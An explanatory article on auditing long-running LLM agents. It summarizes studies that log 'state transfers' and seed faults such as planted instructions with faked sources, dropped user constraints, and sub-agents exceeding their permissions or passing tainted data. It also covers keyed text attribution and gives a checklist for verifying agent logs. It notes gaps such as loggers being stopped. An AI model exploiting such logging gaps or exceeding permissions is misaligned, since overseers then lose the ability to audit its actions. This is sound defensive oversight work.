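Suppose a customer writes early in a long conversation that she wants a replacement for order 4471 and no refund. The harness later summarizes the conversation to save space, leaving out her request, and the agent refunds 80 dollars. The gateway's log records every field of the refund, and nothing in it looks wrong. Whether the log is complete depends on whether the shop counted summarizing the conversation as a relevant action.

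*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* tests how much such steps matter. It calls them state transfers, meaning the moments when a harness moves information between the model's working context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside world. The researchers built middleware that records eight kinds of transfer and ran it on 240 multi-step trajectories. Half were harmless. The other 120 contained a fault from one of six families, with 20 trajectories each:

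- planted instructions with a faked source
- user constraints lost when the harness condensed the context
- memories that lost the limits attached to their source
- approvals reused after a rollback
- rollbacks that left old state on the model's server
- sub-agents that exceeded their permissions or passed on tainted data

They then compared how many faults a checker could find from different logs, and how often it could name the exact step where the fault began:

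| Log | Faults found | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans for AI agents | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| State transfers, checked by fixed rules | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| State transfers, full record | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The tool-call log was enough to locate 20 of the 120 faults, while the full record was enough to locate 118. Fixed rules alone missed only summaries that had dropped a constraint in paraphrased text, a kind of loss that could have caused the refund above. The fields that trace each piece of text to its sources were the most valuable. Without them, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Recording took little time and storage, with a median between 12.5 and 81.6 microseconds per transfer and about 524 bytes per record, but checking paraphrases needs an extra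 model call.

The study's design explains part of the gap. The same researchers chose the fields and the faults, and the fields should reveal those faults. The trajectories also came from controlled tests, not live work. Zero false alarms in 120 harmless runs is a good result, but by the formula for seeded calls it rules out only false-alarm rates above about 2.5%. All the faults were in how the agent handled information. The logger worked throughout, so the study didn't test what happens when someone stops the logger or fills its queue.

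### Rebuilding missing records from surviving text

If a test or an incident reveals missing records, the shop will want to reconstruct them. This is fairly easy for the 15 missing refunds because the payment service has their amounts and times. The shop can add them as late entries labelled with their source, but this won't recover the agent's reasons.

Working out which agent wrote what is much harder if only the agents' text survives. *Auditable Agents* reports results from a method for this case, described in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts its choice of words as it writes. Someone who holds the keys can later test which agent's pattern fits each stretch of text. In conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 82 to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent.

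Nian and colleagues also tried a task closer to an investigation, which was to name the agent responsible for a failure from a transcript. They used three ways of questioning a language model and compared the intact transcript with one from which they had removed the agents' names:

| Questioning method | Names present | Names removed, with keyed text | Names removed, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
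| Whole transcript at once | 54.2% | 24.5% | 4.2% |
| Step by step | 33.1% | 21.5% | 0% |
| Binary search | 42.7% | 22.0% | 0% |

The first two columns of results are for keyed text. Accuracy fell by between a third and a bit more than half when the names disappeared, and the method then blamed the wrong agent, or none, more than three times out of four. The keys still helped a great deal compared with ordinary text. (The 82 to 87% comes from a different task on different data, so it isn't the starting point of this fall.)

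All of this requires the shop to have installed the keys beforehand, and heavy rewriting of the text gradually destroys the signal. A more important limit for a log of API calls is that the method recovers who wrote a passage, not what anyone did. *Auditable Agents* states that a field can't be recovered if it left no trace in any surviving record. Signing the remaining log afterwards doesn't help, because the signature can't show that the log was unaltered before it was signed.

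### Acceptance checklist

A reviewer should ask for raw exports and test results instead of a description of the design. The first item follows Sardianos and colleagues, who want the operator to seal a list of monitored and unmonitored channels before the system starts. With that list, an investigator can later tell whether an absent record has gone missing or was never planned.

| What the log has to satisfy | Evidence to ask for |
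|---|---|
| The operator knows which actions are relevant and which routes lead to them | A list of actions and routes, including the unlogged ones, dated before the tests |
| The log agrees with an independent record in both directions | Raw exports of both logs for a recent month, and an explanation for each unmatched entry |
| No unknown key can issue refunds on the shop's account | A list of all keys with their owners, and the account's total refunds divided among them |
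| The logger records calls on every permitted route | The tester's own list of seeded calls, the matching entries, and the resulting bound for each route |
| Irreversible actions don't continue unrecorded when logging fails | For each fault test, the calls sent, carried out, refused and logged |
| Lost entries leave a gap | A log extract from a test in which someone dropped a record after the gateway had numbered it |
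| A silent logger raises an alarm | The alert from a test in which someone stopped the heartbeats, and the time it took to arrive |
| Nobody has shortened or rewritten the log since | The witness's latest count and fingerprint, obtained directly from the witness |
| The results apply to the current system | Test dates later than the last change to the harness, the gateway, the tools or the credentials |
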